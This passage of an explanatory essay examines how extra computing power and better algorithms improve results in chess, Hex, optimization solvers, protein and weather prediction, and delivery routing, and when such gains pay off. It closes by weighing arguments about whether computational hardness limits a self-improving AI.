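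Estimates of the ceiling differ. The Princeton post cites a research estimate of around 3600, while Kominek sees a limit near 4000 with his own choice of openings and reference ratings. He attributes the ceiling to the length of the game. Two programs that make one mistake per 1,000 moves will mostly draw with each other. If games lasted a million moves, each would make about 1,000 mistakes, and a more accurate rival would have many chances to win.

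### Training compute and search compute in Hex

All the controlled chess tests vary the compute a program uses while playing. Developers can also use more compute beforehand, to train a better player. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the effect of training compute in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex suits the purpose because its board is easy to resize and its games can't end in a draw.

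Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns only by playing against itself. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search uses those suggestions to find better moves, and training teaches the network to choose such moves without the search. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks during training, played them against each other, and compared the best with a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 by 9.

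Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points to the best available player, on every board size. This is 150 points per doubling, about twice the historical figure for chess. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, so three doublings are slightly more than enough to reach perfect play on the next larger board.

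Jones notes that a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins roughly two-thirds of the time, and compares this with a game of chance. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. This might mean that more compute works like a larger pool of strategies to choose from, but Jones cautions that the similarity could be a coincidence.

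Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that the game of chance makes the odds proportional to compute, an exponent of 1, whereas Jones's measurements in Hex imply about 1.3. They repeated the experiment with two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, and found an exponent of 0.55 for both, so doubling the training compute adds about 66 Elo points. They don't know why the exponent is above 1 in Hex and below 1 in the other two games. They suggest that the type of game may matter, or that the difference may arise because Jones's networks grew in both depth and width while theirs grew only in width. In both Connect Four and Pentago, the Elo gains continued until the players were close to perfect, which they checked for Connect Four with a program that solves the game exactly.

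Jones also measured how far extra training can replace search during play. On the 9 by 9 board, a player trained with ten times the compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the search to play equally well. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how much the program will play. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of compute and each move takes one. Training ten times as much takes another 9,000 units and saves 14/15 of a unit per move, so it reduces total compute after about 9,600 moves. A developer who needs only a few games should use the extra compute for search, while one whose program will play millions should train it for longer, until it plays just as well without looking ahead.

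## Separating more compute from better algorithms

A quality-compute curve describes one program. If the delivery firm replaces its program and its computer in the same month, the quality of its routes follows a new curve, and the firm can't tell how much of the change came from each purchase. To find out, it can run the old program on the new computer and the new program on the old one.

The firm can then work out how much more compute the old program would need to find equally good routes, and express the new program's gain as a number of doublings. On the invented curve from the section on measures of quality, the old program's gap is 4 percent after one night and 2 percent after four nights. If the new program reaches 2 percent in one night, its gain equals two doublings of compute.

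The number of doublings a new program is worth can depend on the compute budget. Suppose the new program's gap halves with every doubling of compute and reaches 0.5 percent after four nights. The old program would need 64 nights to match that, so the new program is now worth four doublings. If the old program's gap levelled off at 1 percent, no number of doublings would be enough. Anyone quoting this number should therefore also give the budget.

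### Twenty years of optimization solvers

Firms often write planning problems as *mixed-integer linear programs* (MILPs), linear programs in which some quantities, such as the number of vans to send, must be whole numbers. Commercial MILP solvers solve linear programs and split the problem into cases, much as the optimality proofs for the Korean tour do.

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran solvers from both ends of that period on the same modern computer. For each instance, they compared the fastest solver from each era. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they ran old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine.

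| Source of improvement | Average speedup | Equivalent doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 times | 4.3 |
| Algorithms for linear programs | 9 times | 3.2 |
| Algorithms for MILPs | 50 times | 5.6 |

The factor of 50 comes partly from hardware, because the newer solvers could use eight processor cores and most of the old ones could use only one. The extra cores would explain at most three of the 5.6 doublings in that factor.

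Koch and colleagues could calculate the 50-fold speedup over 20 years only for the 105 of 339 MILP instances that solvers from both eras finished within 24 hours. On those instances, the speedup is one doubling every three and a half years. That looks slow next to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which reports that estimates for various fields often correspond to a doubling every one or two years.

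Most of the progress lies outside that group. Of the 240 instances in a benchmark, 149 remained unsolved after every old solver had run for 24 hours on the modern computer, while the new solvers typically needed under two minutes. Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken, so the speedup for the whole benchmark depends on how failures are scored. If each failure counts as the full time limit, the average speedup is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit raises it to 8,125.

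Longer runs of the old solvers would have helped much less. Giving them 24 hours instead of two, or twelve times the compute, solved only 14 more instances, compared with 149 for the new algorithms.

Newer solvers are faster mainly because they examine fewer cases. On one instance, the old solver worked through 28,354 cases in 32 hours on the Pentium. The new solver finished in 2.7 seconds on the modern machine without splitting the problem into cases. This was almost 44,000 times faster, with the hardware accounting for a factor of about 20.

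The choice of test instances can bias such comparisons. Developers tune new solvers on the public benchmarks, so results on those benchmarks overstate the solvers' improvement. Some measurements also come from people with a stake in the result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed and analysed an earlier benchmark of linear programming progress.

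### When hardware and algorithms interact

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old and new satisfiability solvers on both old and new computers. They took three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran all six on a computer from 1999 and on one bought in 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 instances. The table gives the number of instances that at least one of the three solvers in a group solved.

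| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

Replacing only the computer adds 37 solved instances, and so does replacing only the solvers. Replacing both adds 111, so a third of the total gain appears only when the new solvers run on the new computer. Any division of that third between hardware and algorithms would be arbitrary. The interaction may be larger than measured, because the new solvers on the new computer solved almost every instance, which left little room for further gains.

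Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, partly because the new solvers did better individually. The new solvers solved 106, 98 and 77 instances on the old computer, while the old solvers solved 93, 76 and 71 on the new one. The result applies to a benchmark they chose to be hard for new solvers but not hopeless for old ones.

Faster hardware also helped some programs much more than others. On a computer twenty years newer, the old solver siege solved 93 instances instead of 37, while Grasp, another old solver, solved 76 instead of 73. The winner of a 2019 solver competition came last among the new solvers when run on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern machines.

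A better method can remove the benefit of better hardware. In *Rapid Concurrent GPU-CPU Solvers for Scalable Unit Commitment in Large Power Grids*, Sharadga, Du and Mohammadi (2026) ran two solvers on the problem of deciding which power plants to run and when. They started both at once, one using a graphics processor (GPU) and the other using only ordinary processor cores, and stopped both when either finished. With default settings, the GPU solver finished first in 33 of 45 cases.

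They then made the solvers spend longer simplifying the problem before solving it. In one case, simplification took 235 seconds instead of 123, but the total time fell from 988 seconds to 324. Across six groups of cases, the average speedup ranged from 2.1 to 5.6 times, and the GPU solver no longer finished first in any of the 45 cases.

### How often algorithms improve

MILP and satisfiability solvers have commercial users and regular competitions, so their progress may not be typical. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) surveys 113 problems from computer science textbooks. For each, it compares the worst-case number of steps in the first known exact algorithm and in later ones.

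One example is finding the consecutive stretch of a list with the largest total. The obvious method adds up every possible stretch from scratch. A better method extends each stretch one number at a time and updates the running total. For a list of a million numbers, this is about a million times faster.

Nearly half the problems saw little or no progress, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, mostly because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential one. The gain also depends on input size, because a lower growth rate saves more computation on longer inputs. The last column of the next table converts the median annual gain into doublings over 20 years.

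| Instance size | Problems whose algorithms improved faster than hardware | Median gain per year | Doublings over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% | 1.7 |
| One million | 30% | 15% | 4.0 |
| One billion | 43% | 28% | 7.1 |

Hardware improved a little every year, but the algorithms for a typical problem had only one or two large improvements in their whole history, so the annual rates make algorithmic progress look steadier than it was. Sherry and Thompson also ignore constant factors. This made almost no difference for the 65 percent of problems on which they checked it, but the fastest known methods for multiplying large matrices have constants so large that nobody uses them.

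Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* that accepting approximate answers had produced significantly faster algorithms for only about a fifth of 118 problems. Some of those gains are enormous, since between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems have polynomial-time approximations. But for any given instance size and permitted error, 85 to 90 percent of all the problems showed no noticeable speedup.

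Both surveys leave out heuristics without guarantees, such as the delivery firm's route-finding program, so the firm can't use the surveys to estimate how soon to expect a better program.

### Abandoning the old curve

Protein structure prediction shows that an old method's scaling curve can be a poor guide to how well a new method will perform. Older programs such as Rosetta searched for a low-energy shape separately for each protein, and ten times the compute added about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale for the hardest proteins. In the field's regular blind test, the best median score on such proteins was around 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to almost 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version reached 87 in 2020. If Rosetta's gain per tenfold increase had stayed constant, going from 40 to 87 would have taken about 10¹⁵⁷ times the compute.

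AlphaFold is a neural network that learned from known protein structures and from the sequences of related proteins. DeepMind reported that the final training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. The trained network can predict the structure of a medium-sized protein in minutes on one GPU. The 11 days don't include earlier experiments or the decades of laboratory work that produced the known structures.

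Weather forecasting has changed in a similar way. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, which it published in 2023, on 39 years of weather data to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead. GraphCast repeats this step to forecast further ahead. It makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip, whereas a conventional program, which calculates the weather in each box of a grid, can take hours on a supercomputer. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European forecast on about 90 percent of the 1,380 measures DeepMind tested.

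The minute of running time excludes training, which used most of the compute. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips, or 1.3 million chip-minutes. If a weather service makes four forecasts a day for five years, training adds nearly three chip-hours to each of the 7,300 forecasts. The total compute per forecast is then almost 180 times the running time alone, though still far less than the supercomputer uses.

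GraphCast still depends on conventional weather programs. Its training data came from a physics-based model that combined scattered observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere, and each new forecast starts from a picture made in much the same way.

### Using AI to search for algorithms

AlphaFold and GraphCast replace the old program with a trained network. AI systems can also write programs that run without the AI. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, people supply a starting program and another program that scores candidates. A language model proposes changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version. The system keeps the best versions and some that differ from them, then gives the model a selection to base its next proposals on.

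Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better way of assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. If a machine's memory is full while half its processor is idle, no further job fits and the idle half is wasted. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing a machine for each job, and Google says the formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing resources. That is only a hundredth of a doubling in computing power, but in a fleet of 100,000 machines it would equal 700 extra machines.

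In 2025, researchers also used AlphaEvolve to tighten limits on approximation. One problem was to divide the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible connect different groups. Proofs of hardness for such problems rely on small networks called *gadgets*, which translate the conditions of a known hard problem into links. A computer can score gadgets automatically, so AlphaEvolve is well suited to searching for them. The researchers used the new gadgets to prove that guaranteeing more than 98.7 percent of the optimum is NP-hard, lowering the previous limit of 98.83 percent. The tighter limit does not provide a better way to solve the problem.

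Programming contests compare AI systems with people on the same task. In AtCoder's heuristic contests, entrants write programs for an optimization problem that is too hard to solve exactly. OpenAI's entry came second to the programmer Przemysław Dębiak in the ten-hour world final in July 2025. Sakana AI reported that its agent won a four-hour contest in December 2025 against about 800 entrants, at a cost of roughly $1,300.

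Every submitted program runs under the same time limit, so the ranking compares the algorithms rather than the compute used to run them. The limit does not equalize the compute used to write the programs. To express the winner's lead in doublings of compute, we would have to give the other programs more time and measure how much they need to catch up.

### Solvers written for one kind of instance

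The delivery firm's lists of stops resemble one another, so its program doesn't need to work well on every possible list. In *Distribution-Aware Programming*, Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had a language model write solvers for 21 families of similar instances, covering seven optimization problems. The model examined 64 sample instances, proposed a pattern they might share, wrote code to check for it, and then wrote a solver that exploits it. The solver went through several rounds of testing and revision, and the finished version runs without the model.

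On new instances from the same families, the solvers took about 13 milliseconds on average and scored 0.971, where 1 is optimal. They were 345 times as fast as Gurobi. Choosing the best existing method for each problem scored slightly higher, at 0.98, but took 43 times as long as the solvers. However, Koganti and colleagues had built a hidden regularity into each family, so there was always one to find.

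They also tested the approach on instances from a public programming competition. One problem was to find the smallest set of points in a network such that every other point is linked to one of them. The AI-written solver took 2.9 seconds, while the competition programs ran 75 to 125 times as long and found sets about 3 percent smaller. This ratio exaggerates the algorithm's advantage, because the competition programs keep improving their solutions until time runs out. In a further test of three competition programs, none had matched the AI-written solver's quality after 10 seconds, but all three had surpassed it after 30 seconds. At equal quality, the AI-written solver was therefore between about 3.5 and 10 times as fast, which is equivalent to two or three doublings of computing power, rather than the six or seven implied by the ratio of running times.

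An even larger figure has the same weakness. In a competition track for exact solvers, programs must draw a network with the fewest crossing links. On instances from that track, the AI-written solver was 34,000 times as fast as the best competition program that solved every instance, but the AI-written solver's drawings had 3.4 percent more crossings. Most of the competition program's extra time therefore went toward a result that the AI-written solver didn't achieve.

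*Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language models revising a solver often break working code while trying to fix something else. In one run, a solver that gave valid solutions on all five test instances gave none after a large rewrite. The paper's system limits the model to smaller changes as the solver succeeds on more instances, and sends it a few representative errors instead of every error message. Across nine problems, the system averaged 80 percent, compared with 67 percent for the best earlier method, and used less language-model compute. Three earlier methods did better than the system on a problem about family trees.

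A language model can also help while the solver is running. In *ViTSP* (Yin, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a model looks at a picture of the current tour and marks areas that seem worth improving, and an exact solver then reoptimizes them. On 33 standard instances with 1,000 to 88,000 stops, the average gap was 0.24 percent. Yin and colleagues report better tours than LKH-3, a version of Helsgaun's program, in the same running time. But the two methods didn't use equal compute, because ViTSP's model runs on a remote server. The model also has to run again for every new instance.

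### When the search pays for itself

Searching for a better algorithm can be a better use of compute than running the existing one, depending on how often people will use the new algorithm. According to Koganti and colleagues, the compute used in the search, divided by the number of uses, must be less than the compute saved per use.

Suppose a night of computing costs the delivery firm 20 euros, and for 6,000 euros an AI system can find a program that needs one night to find a route as good as the old program finds in four. If the firm would otherwise pay for four nights per route, the new program saves it 60 euros per route, and the search pays for itself after 100 routes. At one route per depot per day, that takes 100 days for a firm with one depot and two days for a firm with 50.

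The break-even point comes much later if the firm would never have paid for four nights. Suppose it now runs the old program for one night and drives 104 km, and the new program shortens the route to 102 km but saves no computing. If each kilometre costs 1 euro, the search for the new program pays for itself only after 3,000 routes, or more than eight years at one depot. Between 100 and 3,000 routes, finding a better algorithm costs less than running the old one for longer, but continuing to run the old one for a single night costs the least.

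The search may also fail. If only one search in four succeeds and each costs 6,000 euros, the expected cost of a success is 24,000 euros, and both break-even points are four times as far away. The firm's deliveries may change before it breaks even, leaving it with a program specialized for lists of stops it no longer has.

The quality of an algorithm found by search also depends on how much compute the search uses. After one round of revision, Koganti and colleagues' solver for the travelling salesman problem was 8.7 times as fast as the model's first attempt, and after four rounds it was 40.6 times as fast. For a problem related to MAX-3SAT, further rounds brought no improvement. A firm can therefore stop revising when the next round would cost more than it is likely to save over the solver's remaining uses.

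A new algorithm can be worth finding for a single use if the old program can't do the job at all. In the MILP study, a company that needed an exact solution to one of the 149 unsolved instances could have run an old solver for a day on a modern computer and still had no proven optimum. If the solution was worth more to the company than the cost of finding a new algorithm, that one instance would have justified the expense.

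## Turning better solutions into a practical advantage

The delivery firm can now estimate how many kilometres a second night of computing would save. The value of that saving depends on how a shorter route affects the firm's costs and income. A 1 percent saving can win one firm a large contract and be worthless to another.

### Savings in proportion to distance

If the firm pays for fuel and drivers by the kilometre, a route 1 percent shorter saves 1 percent of those costs. On a 100 km daily route at 1 euro per kilometre, that is 1 euro a day. A large fleet can save this on each of thousands of routes.

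*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes ORION, a program that puts each UPS driver's stops in order. It combines versions of the Lin-Kernighan method, simulated annealing and other techniques. Once all 55,000 of its US drivers used ORION, UPS expected to save $300 million to $400 million and 100 million miles a year, or about seven miles per driver per working day. According to FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25*, cutting one mile per driver per day is worth $50 million a year to UPS.

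UPS had revenue of $58 billion in 2015 and a net profit of $4.8 billion. The expected saving, before tax, is 0.5 to 0.7 percent of that revenue but 6 to 8 percent of the profit. *Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly argues that removing the last 1 to 2 percent of inefficiency from planning would be a major advantage for shipping companies in general, because their profit margins are only a few percent. The size of the effect depends on how much of a company's cost varies with distance. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 million euros and costs of 97 million. Routes 1 percent shorter raise its profit by 10 percent if 30 million of those costs vary with distance, but by less than 2 percent if only 5 million do.

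ORION replaced routes that drivers had largely worked out themselves, so its savings don't measure the value of a faster computer. For a rough estimate, suppose each driver covers 100 miles a day and doubling the compute shortens the route by 0.1 percent, near the low end of the gains that Johnson and McGeoch measured on 10,000 random cities. (With only about 150 stops per driver, a good program may already be so close to the optimum that the real gain is smaller.) The doubling would then save each driver a tenth of a mile a day, worth $5 million a year to UPS. ORION runs its optimizations on 168 servers. If another 168 cost $10,000 each, they would pay for themselves in about four months. A firm with one van would save about $90 a year, so it would need more than a century to recover the price of one server.

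### Requirements that a solution must meet

Sometimes a better solution has no practical value until the improvement is large enough to meet a requirement. Suppose the firm's drivers work eight-hour shifts and tomorrow's deliveries take 156 hours in total. The firm needs 20 vans, because 19 cover only 152 hours. If better routes cut the total by 1 percent, to 154.4 hours, or by 2 percent, to 152.9 hours, the firm still needs all 20 vans. A 3 percent cut brings the total down to 151.3 hours, and 19 vans are enough.

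On another day the deliveries might take 153 hours, and a 1 percent reduction would be enough to save a van. If the daily total is equally likely to be anywhere between 152 and 160 hours, a 1 percent reduction saves a van on about one day in five. Over a year, the savings are therefore roughly proportional to the improvement, as long as the firm can choose the number of vans each day. This averaging doesn't apply to a firm with a single client and a single requirement.

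Oil drilling works the same way, because a well either finds oil or doesn't. Thompson and colleagues cite a cost of $4.9 million to $8.3 million for drilling one onshore well. If better computing raised the success rate by one percentage point, a company that drills 100 wells would drill one fewer dry well on average, while a company that drills only one would almost certainly see no difference.

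### Contests

In a contest, the payoff depends on which side does better, even if the difference is small. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If there were no draws, Komodo would have a 94 percent chance of winning each game and would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches, because Carlsen would have to win at least three games to take a match.

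If games can be drawn, a score of 0.94 could also come from 88 percent wins and 12 percent draws. Komodo would then never lose a five-game match, and would tie one only by drawing every game, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

The next table gives the chance of winning a match if there are no draws and games are independent. The middle row is the expected score from one doubling of compute if a doubling adds 73 Elo points.

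| Chance of winning a game | 5 games | 25 games | 101 games | 1,001 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 54% | 58% | 66% | 90% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 94% | 99.8% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The stronger player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. If a player wins a fraction 0.5 + e of the games, a match of about 1/e² games gives that player a 98 percent chance of winning. A player who wins 60 percent of games needs about 100 games for that chance, and one who wins 52 percent needs about 2,500. A long match may not help the stronger side if the games aren't independent. For example, an opponent who finds one opening that the program always plays badly can use it repeatedly.

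A firm can win a whole contract with a slightly better solution and still make little profit. Suppose two firms bid for the same delivery contract. One can do the work for 980,000 euros, and the other has better routes that cut its costs by about 1 percent, to 970,000. If both know each other's costs, the second firm can bid just under 980,000 and take all the revenue, but its profit is only about 10,000 euros.

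Gains in a contest also cancel if both sides make them. If two evenly matched chess programs both double their compute, each still scores 50 percent against the other. Gains in delivery routing don't cancel in this way, because two firms that both double their compute both drive fewer kilometres, although competition may force them to pass the savings on to their customers.

### Gains that accumulate

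Small gains compound only if the owner can reinvest them at a similar return, as an investor can. Over 30 years, money grows 5.7-fold at 6 percent a year and 4.3-fold at 5 percent, so an investor who earns the extra percentage point ends up with a third more money.

The delivery firm's savings add up but don't compound. A program that saves 1 km today will save the same 1 km tomorrow. If the firm spends the money it saves on more compute, the return soon falls. On the invented curve from the section on measures of quality, the second night of computing saves 1.17 km, the next two nights save 0.41 km each and the next four save 0.15 km each. The firm might do better to buy vans and serve more customers, until it runs out of customers nearby.

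Solving one problem better can help with another. Holland and colleagues expected no further gains at a package centre once ORION was in place, but savings kept growing in the second year and beyond. Planners could predict more accurately how long each driver would need, so they could better divide the packages among the vans.

Small improvements also compound when every step of a long task has to succeed. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds 36 percent of the time. Halving the failure rate of each step raises this to 60 percent. But if each step already succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, halving the failure rate raises the whole task's success rate only from 98 to 99 percent.

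### Deadlines and the value of further computation

The value of a solution can also depend on when it arrives. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Each object comes into view from behind a partition, and the robot has to identify it before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses its picture of the object, the more likely it is to be right, but a correct answer is useless once the object has gone.

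Dean and Boddy coined the term *anytime algorithm* for a program that has an answer whenever people stop it and whose answers improve the longer it runs. Local search can work this way because it always has a complete route. Suppose instead that a solver gives no answer until it finishes, which takes eight hours, and the vans leave after seven. Its plan arrives too late to use. On a machine twice as fast, the solver finishes in four hours, so the extra speed is worth as much as the plan itself.

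A computer may also have to divide its time among tasks with different deadlines. Suppose van A leaves at 6 a.m., van B leaves at 7 a.m., and the computer is free from 4 a.m. Successive hours of planning save 6, 3 and 1 km on A's route, and 4, 2 and 1 km on B's. If the computer always works on the route with the larger next gain, it spends the first hour on A and the other two on B, and saves 12 km. Dean and Boddy's method assigns the last hour first. Only B can use the hour after 6 a.m., so that hour goes to B and saves 4 km. The two earlier hours go to A and save 9 km, for a total of 13 km.

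The division is harder when one program's result is another's input, for example when one program assigns packages to vans and a second plans each van's route. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to manage systems that combine several anytime algorithms.

For a single task, the rule is to stop computing when the next unit of time costs more than the improvement it brings. I. J. Good proposed using this idea to control chess programs in 1968, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it further in the late 1980s. The *value of a computation* is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. Suppose the firm knows that route A is 104 km long and that route B is either 103 or 107 km, with equal probability. Without further computing, it chooses A. If the firm first works out B's length, it drives 103 km half the time and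 104 km otherwise, which saves 0.5 km on average. The computation is worthwhile if it costs less than driving half a kilometre. If B can't be shorter than 104.5 km, the computation is worthless, because the firm will choose A whatever the result.

Under the rule, the firm may be better off buying no extra compute. At the last section's prices of 20 euros per night of computing and 1 euro per kilometre, a second night saves 1.17 euros each time the van drives the route, so it pays for itself only if the firm uses the same route at least 18 times.

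UPS drivers leave as soon as their vans are loaded, and the list of stops isn't certain until then. According to Holland and colleagues, one idle minute per driver per day would cost $15 million a year. Since cutting a mile from the average daily route saves $50 million a year, making drivers wait a minute for a better route is worthwhile only if it shortens the average route by more than 0.3 miles. If doubling the running time saves a tenth of a mile, it justifies up to 20 seconds of waiting, so it is worth extending a run from 10 to 20 seconds but not from 40 to 80.

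UPS avoids most of the waiting by replanning every route from scratch once a minute during the four hours of loading. Its ORION system can plan 30,000 routes a minute on 168 servers with 16 processor cores each, so a route gets about five seconds on one core. Holland and colleagues rejected an exact approach because it would have taken too long.

A faster rival's lead is also usually bigger when the deadline is tight. On the invented curve, a rival with twice the firm's compute finds a route 1.17 km shorter than the firm's if the firm has time for one night's worth of computing, and 0.29 km shorter if it has time for 16 nights' worth. With enough time, both find the shortest route and the rival's extra speed gives it no advantage.

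### Errors in the data

UPS's first version of ORION failed its road tests, partly because the map put customers in the wrong places and the recorded distances and travel times differed significantly from the real ones. The routes also ignored the order of the packages in the van and left some business deliveries until late in the day. Extra compute would not have fixed these faults, because the software would still have been using inaccurate data and leaving out the same delivery requirements.

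UPS bought a commercial map and corrected it with location data from its vans and its drivers' handheld computers. Preparing one route for ORION took six days of work on average, including training and corrections to the data. For 55,000 routes, that comes to 330,000 working days.

Even with a good map, further optimization eventually achieves little. If the recorded length of each link is typically wrong by 50 metres, and the errors are independent, the calculated saving from a 2-opt move, which involves four links, is typically wrong by 100 metres. A move that appears to save 20 metres then makes the real route longer about 40 percent of the time. An error that affects all distances equally, such as making each one 3 percent too short, does no harm because the shortest route on the map is still the shortest on the road.

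### The optimizer's curse

If the firm tries several changes to its program and adopts the one with the largest measured saving, that change probably benefited from a lucky measurement. Its true saving is likely smaller than measured. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

If three changes are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 1 km, the largest measured saving is on average 0.85 km too high. The overestimate is smaller if the changes really differ. With true savings 1 km apart, it averages 0.54 km, and the firm picks the best change 73 percent of the time. With true savings 2 km apart, it averages 0.21 km, and the firm picks the best change 92 percent of the time. These values come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave the overestimates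 in the last two cases as only 0.22 and 0.05 km.

Searching more options makes the disappointment larger. With 30 equally good options, it is about two standard errors, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. With 1,000, it is 3.2. Because the options are equally good, the whole apparent gain from picking the best-looking one is measurement error. In the section on repeated attempts, the best of 1,000 runs also beat the average by 3.2 standard deviations, but that route really was shorter, because the firm could calculate the length of each route exactly.

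In practice, options usually differ in both true value and measurement error. If the true savings vary as much as the errors do, the change that looks best out of 100 appears to save 3.5 km more than the average change but really saves 1.8 km more. Searching more options still helps in this case, but only about half as much as it appears to.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each measurement with what the firm already knows about such changes. Suppose past changes saved 1 km on average, with a standard deviation of 1 km. Change A has a measured saving of 5 km with a standard error of 2 km, and change B has a measured saving of 3 km with a standard error of 0.5 km. The adjustment moves both figures towards 1 km, and it moves the less reliable one further. A's estimate falls to 1.8 km and B's to 2.6 km, so the firm should adopt B.

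*Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) objects that the necessary probabilities may not be available. It recommends looking for an option that is good enough even if the estimates are badly wrong. The firm could also use hierarchical Bayesian analysis to estimate the probabilities from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from 2007 both use this method. If 100 measured savings have a variance of 2 and measurement error has a variance of 1, the true savings have a variance of about 1. The firm still has to know how large its measurement errors are, which it can find out by repeating some tests.

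### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose a forecast's error starts at 1 percent, doubles every two days, and makes the forecast useless once it exceeds 32 percent. The forecast is useful for five doublings, or ten days. Halving the error in the measurements adds two days. A useful 20-day forecast needs measurements 32 times as accurate, and a 30-day forecast needs measurements 1,024 times as accurate.

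With the original measurements, even a perfect simulation would fail after ten days. Extra compute helps only if the simulation adds large errors of its own, for example because its grid is too coarse, or if a better calculation can estimate the starting conditions more accurately from the same observations.

Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather prediction is worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy. Most of that value could come from the accuracy that forecasts already have, so a weather agency can't use the figure to decide how much to pay for another third of a degree.

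### Opponents who can enlarge the problem

The delivery firm's rival cannot add stops to the firm's list, but in other conflicts one side can make the other's problem much harder with very little effort. A cipher with a key of k bits has 2^k possible keys, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all and cancels one doubling of the attacker's compute. At a trillion keys per second, trying every 128-bit key takes about 10¹⁹ years. A million times the compute shortens this to 10¹³ years, and the defender can restore the original time by adding 20 bits.

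Attackers therefore look for ways around the cipher. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods from the documents Edward Snowden leaked about the US National Security Agency, including hiding bugs in computers intercepted in the mail and using legal orders to obtain private keys. A longer key makes neither method harder. Extra compute can help an attacker search software for flaws, but it can also help the defender find and fix them first. To judge what an attacker gains from more compute, we need to consider the easiest available attack, which is rarely trying every key.

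### A checklist for a real task

1. Work out what a solution 1 percent better would change. If it lowers a cost, multiply the saving by the number of times the task recurs.
2. If the solution has to meet a requirement, measure how far the current one falls short. For a task that recurs with varying inputs, estimate how often the improvement would make the difference.
3. In a contest, find out whether the rival can buy the same compute and how many independent rounds there are. Check what the winner actually earns.
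4. Add up repeated gains. Compound them only if there is something to reinvest them in at a similar return.
5. Compare the gain from the next doubling with the cost of the compute and the delay, and check that the answer will arrive before the deadline.
6. If the remaining gap is smaller than the effect of errors in the data, spend the money on better data.
7. If the options' scores are uncertain estimates, adjust them for their reliability before choosing the highest.
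8. Ask whether an opponent can cancel the gain cheaply, and whether there is an easier way around the problem.

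## Judging claims about a faster AI

Some writers conclude that because problems like the travelling salesman problem are computationally hard, even a far superior AI would do only slightly better than people. Others think the hardness theorems have almost no bearing on how such an AI would compare with people. We can check these claims one task at a time, using the guarantees and measurements from the earlier sections.

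### Arguments that hardness limits AI

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still, at ever shorter intervals. He objects that the difficulty of most real problems grows faster than linearly with their size. Even the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules take a number of steps proportional to the square of the problem's size. The difficulty of designing minds might grow in a similar way.

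Suppose that designing an AI of intelligence I takes I² units of work, and that designers do work in proportion to their own intelligence. A human team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2, so the team does four units of work per generation. The AI does eight, which is enough to design a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.83, a gain of about 40 percent. The next gain is 19 percent, and the gains keep shrinking. Intelligence never exceeds 4, because an AI of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work, only enough to design another AI of intelligence 4.

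Naam originally wrote in his essay that the first AI could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by Gwern Branwen, objects that the AI could do better just by copying itself. The 70 percent figure came from mistakenly dividing by √2 instead of multiplying. Naam's corrected figures avoid this objection but still imply a ceiling on intelligence.

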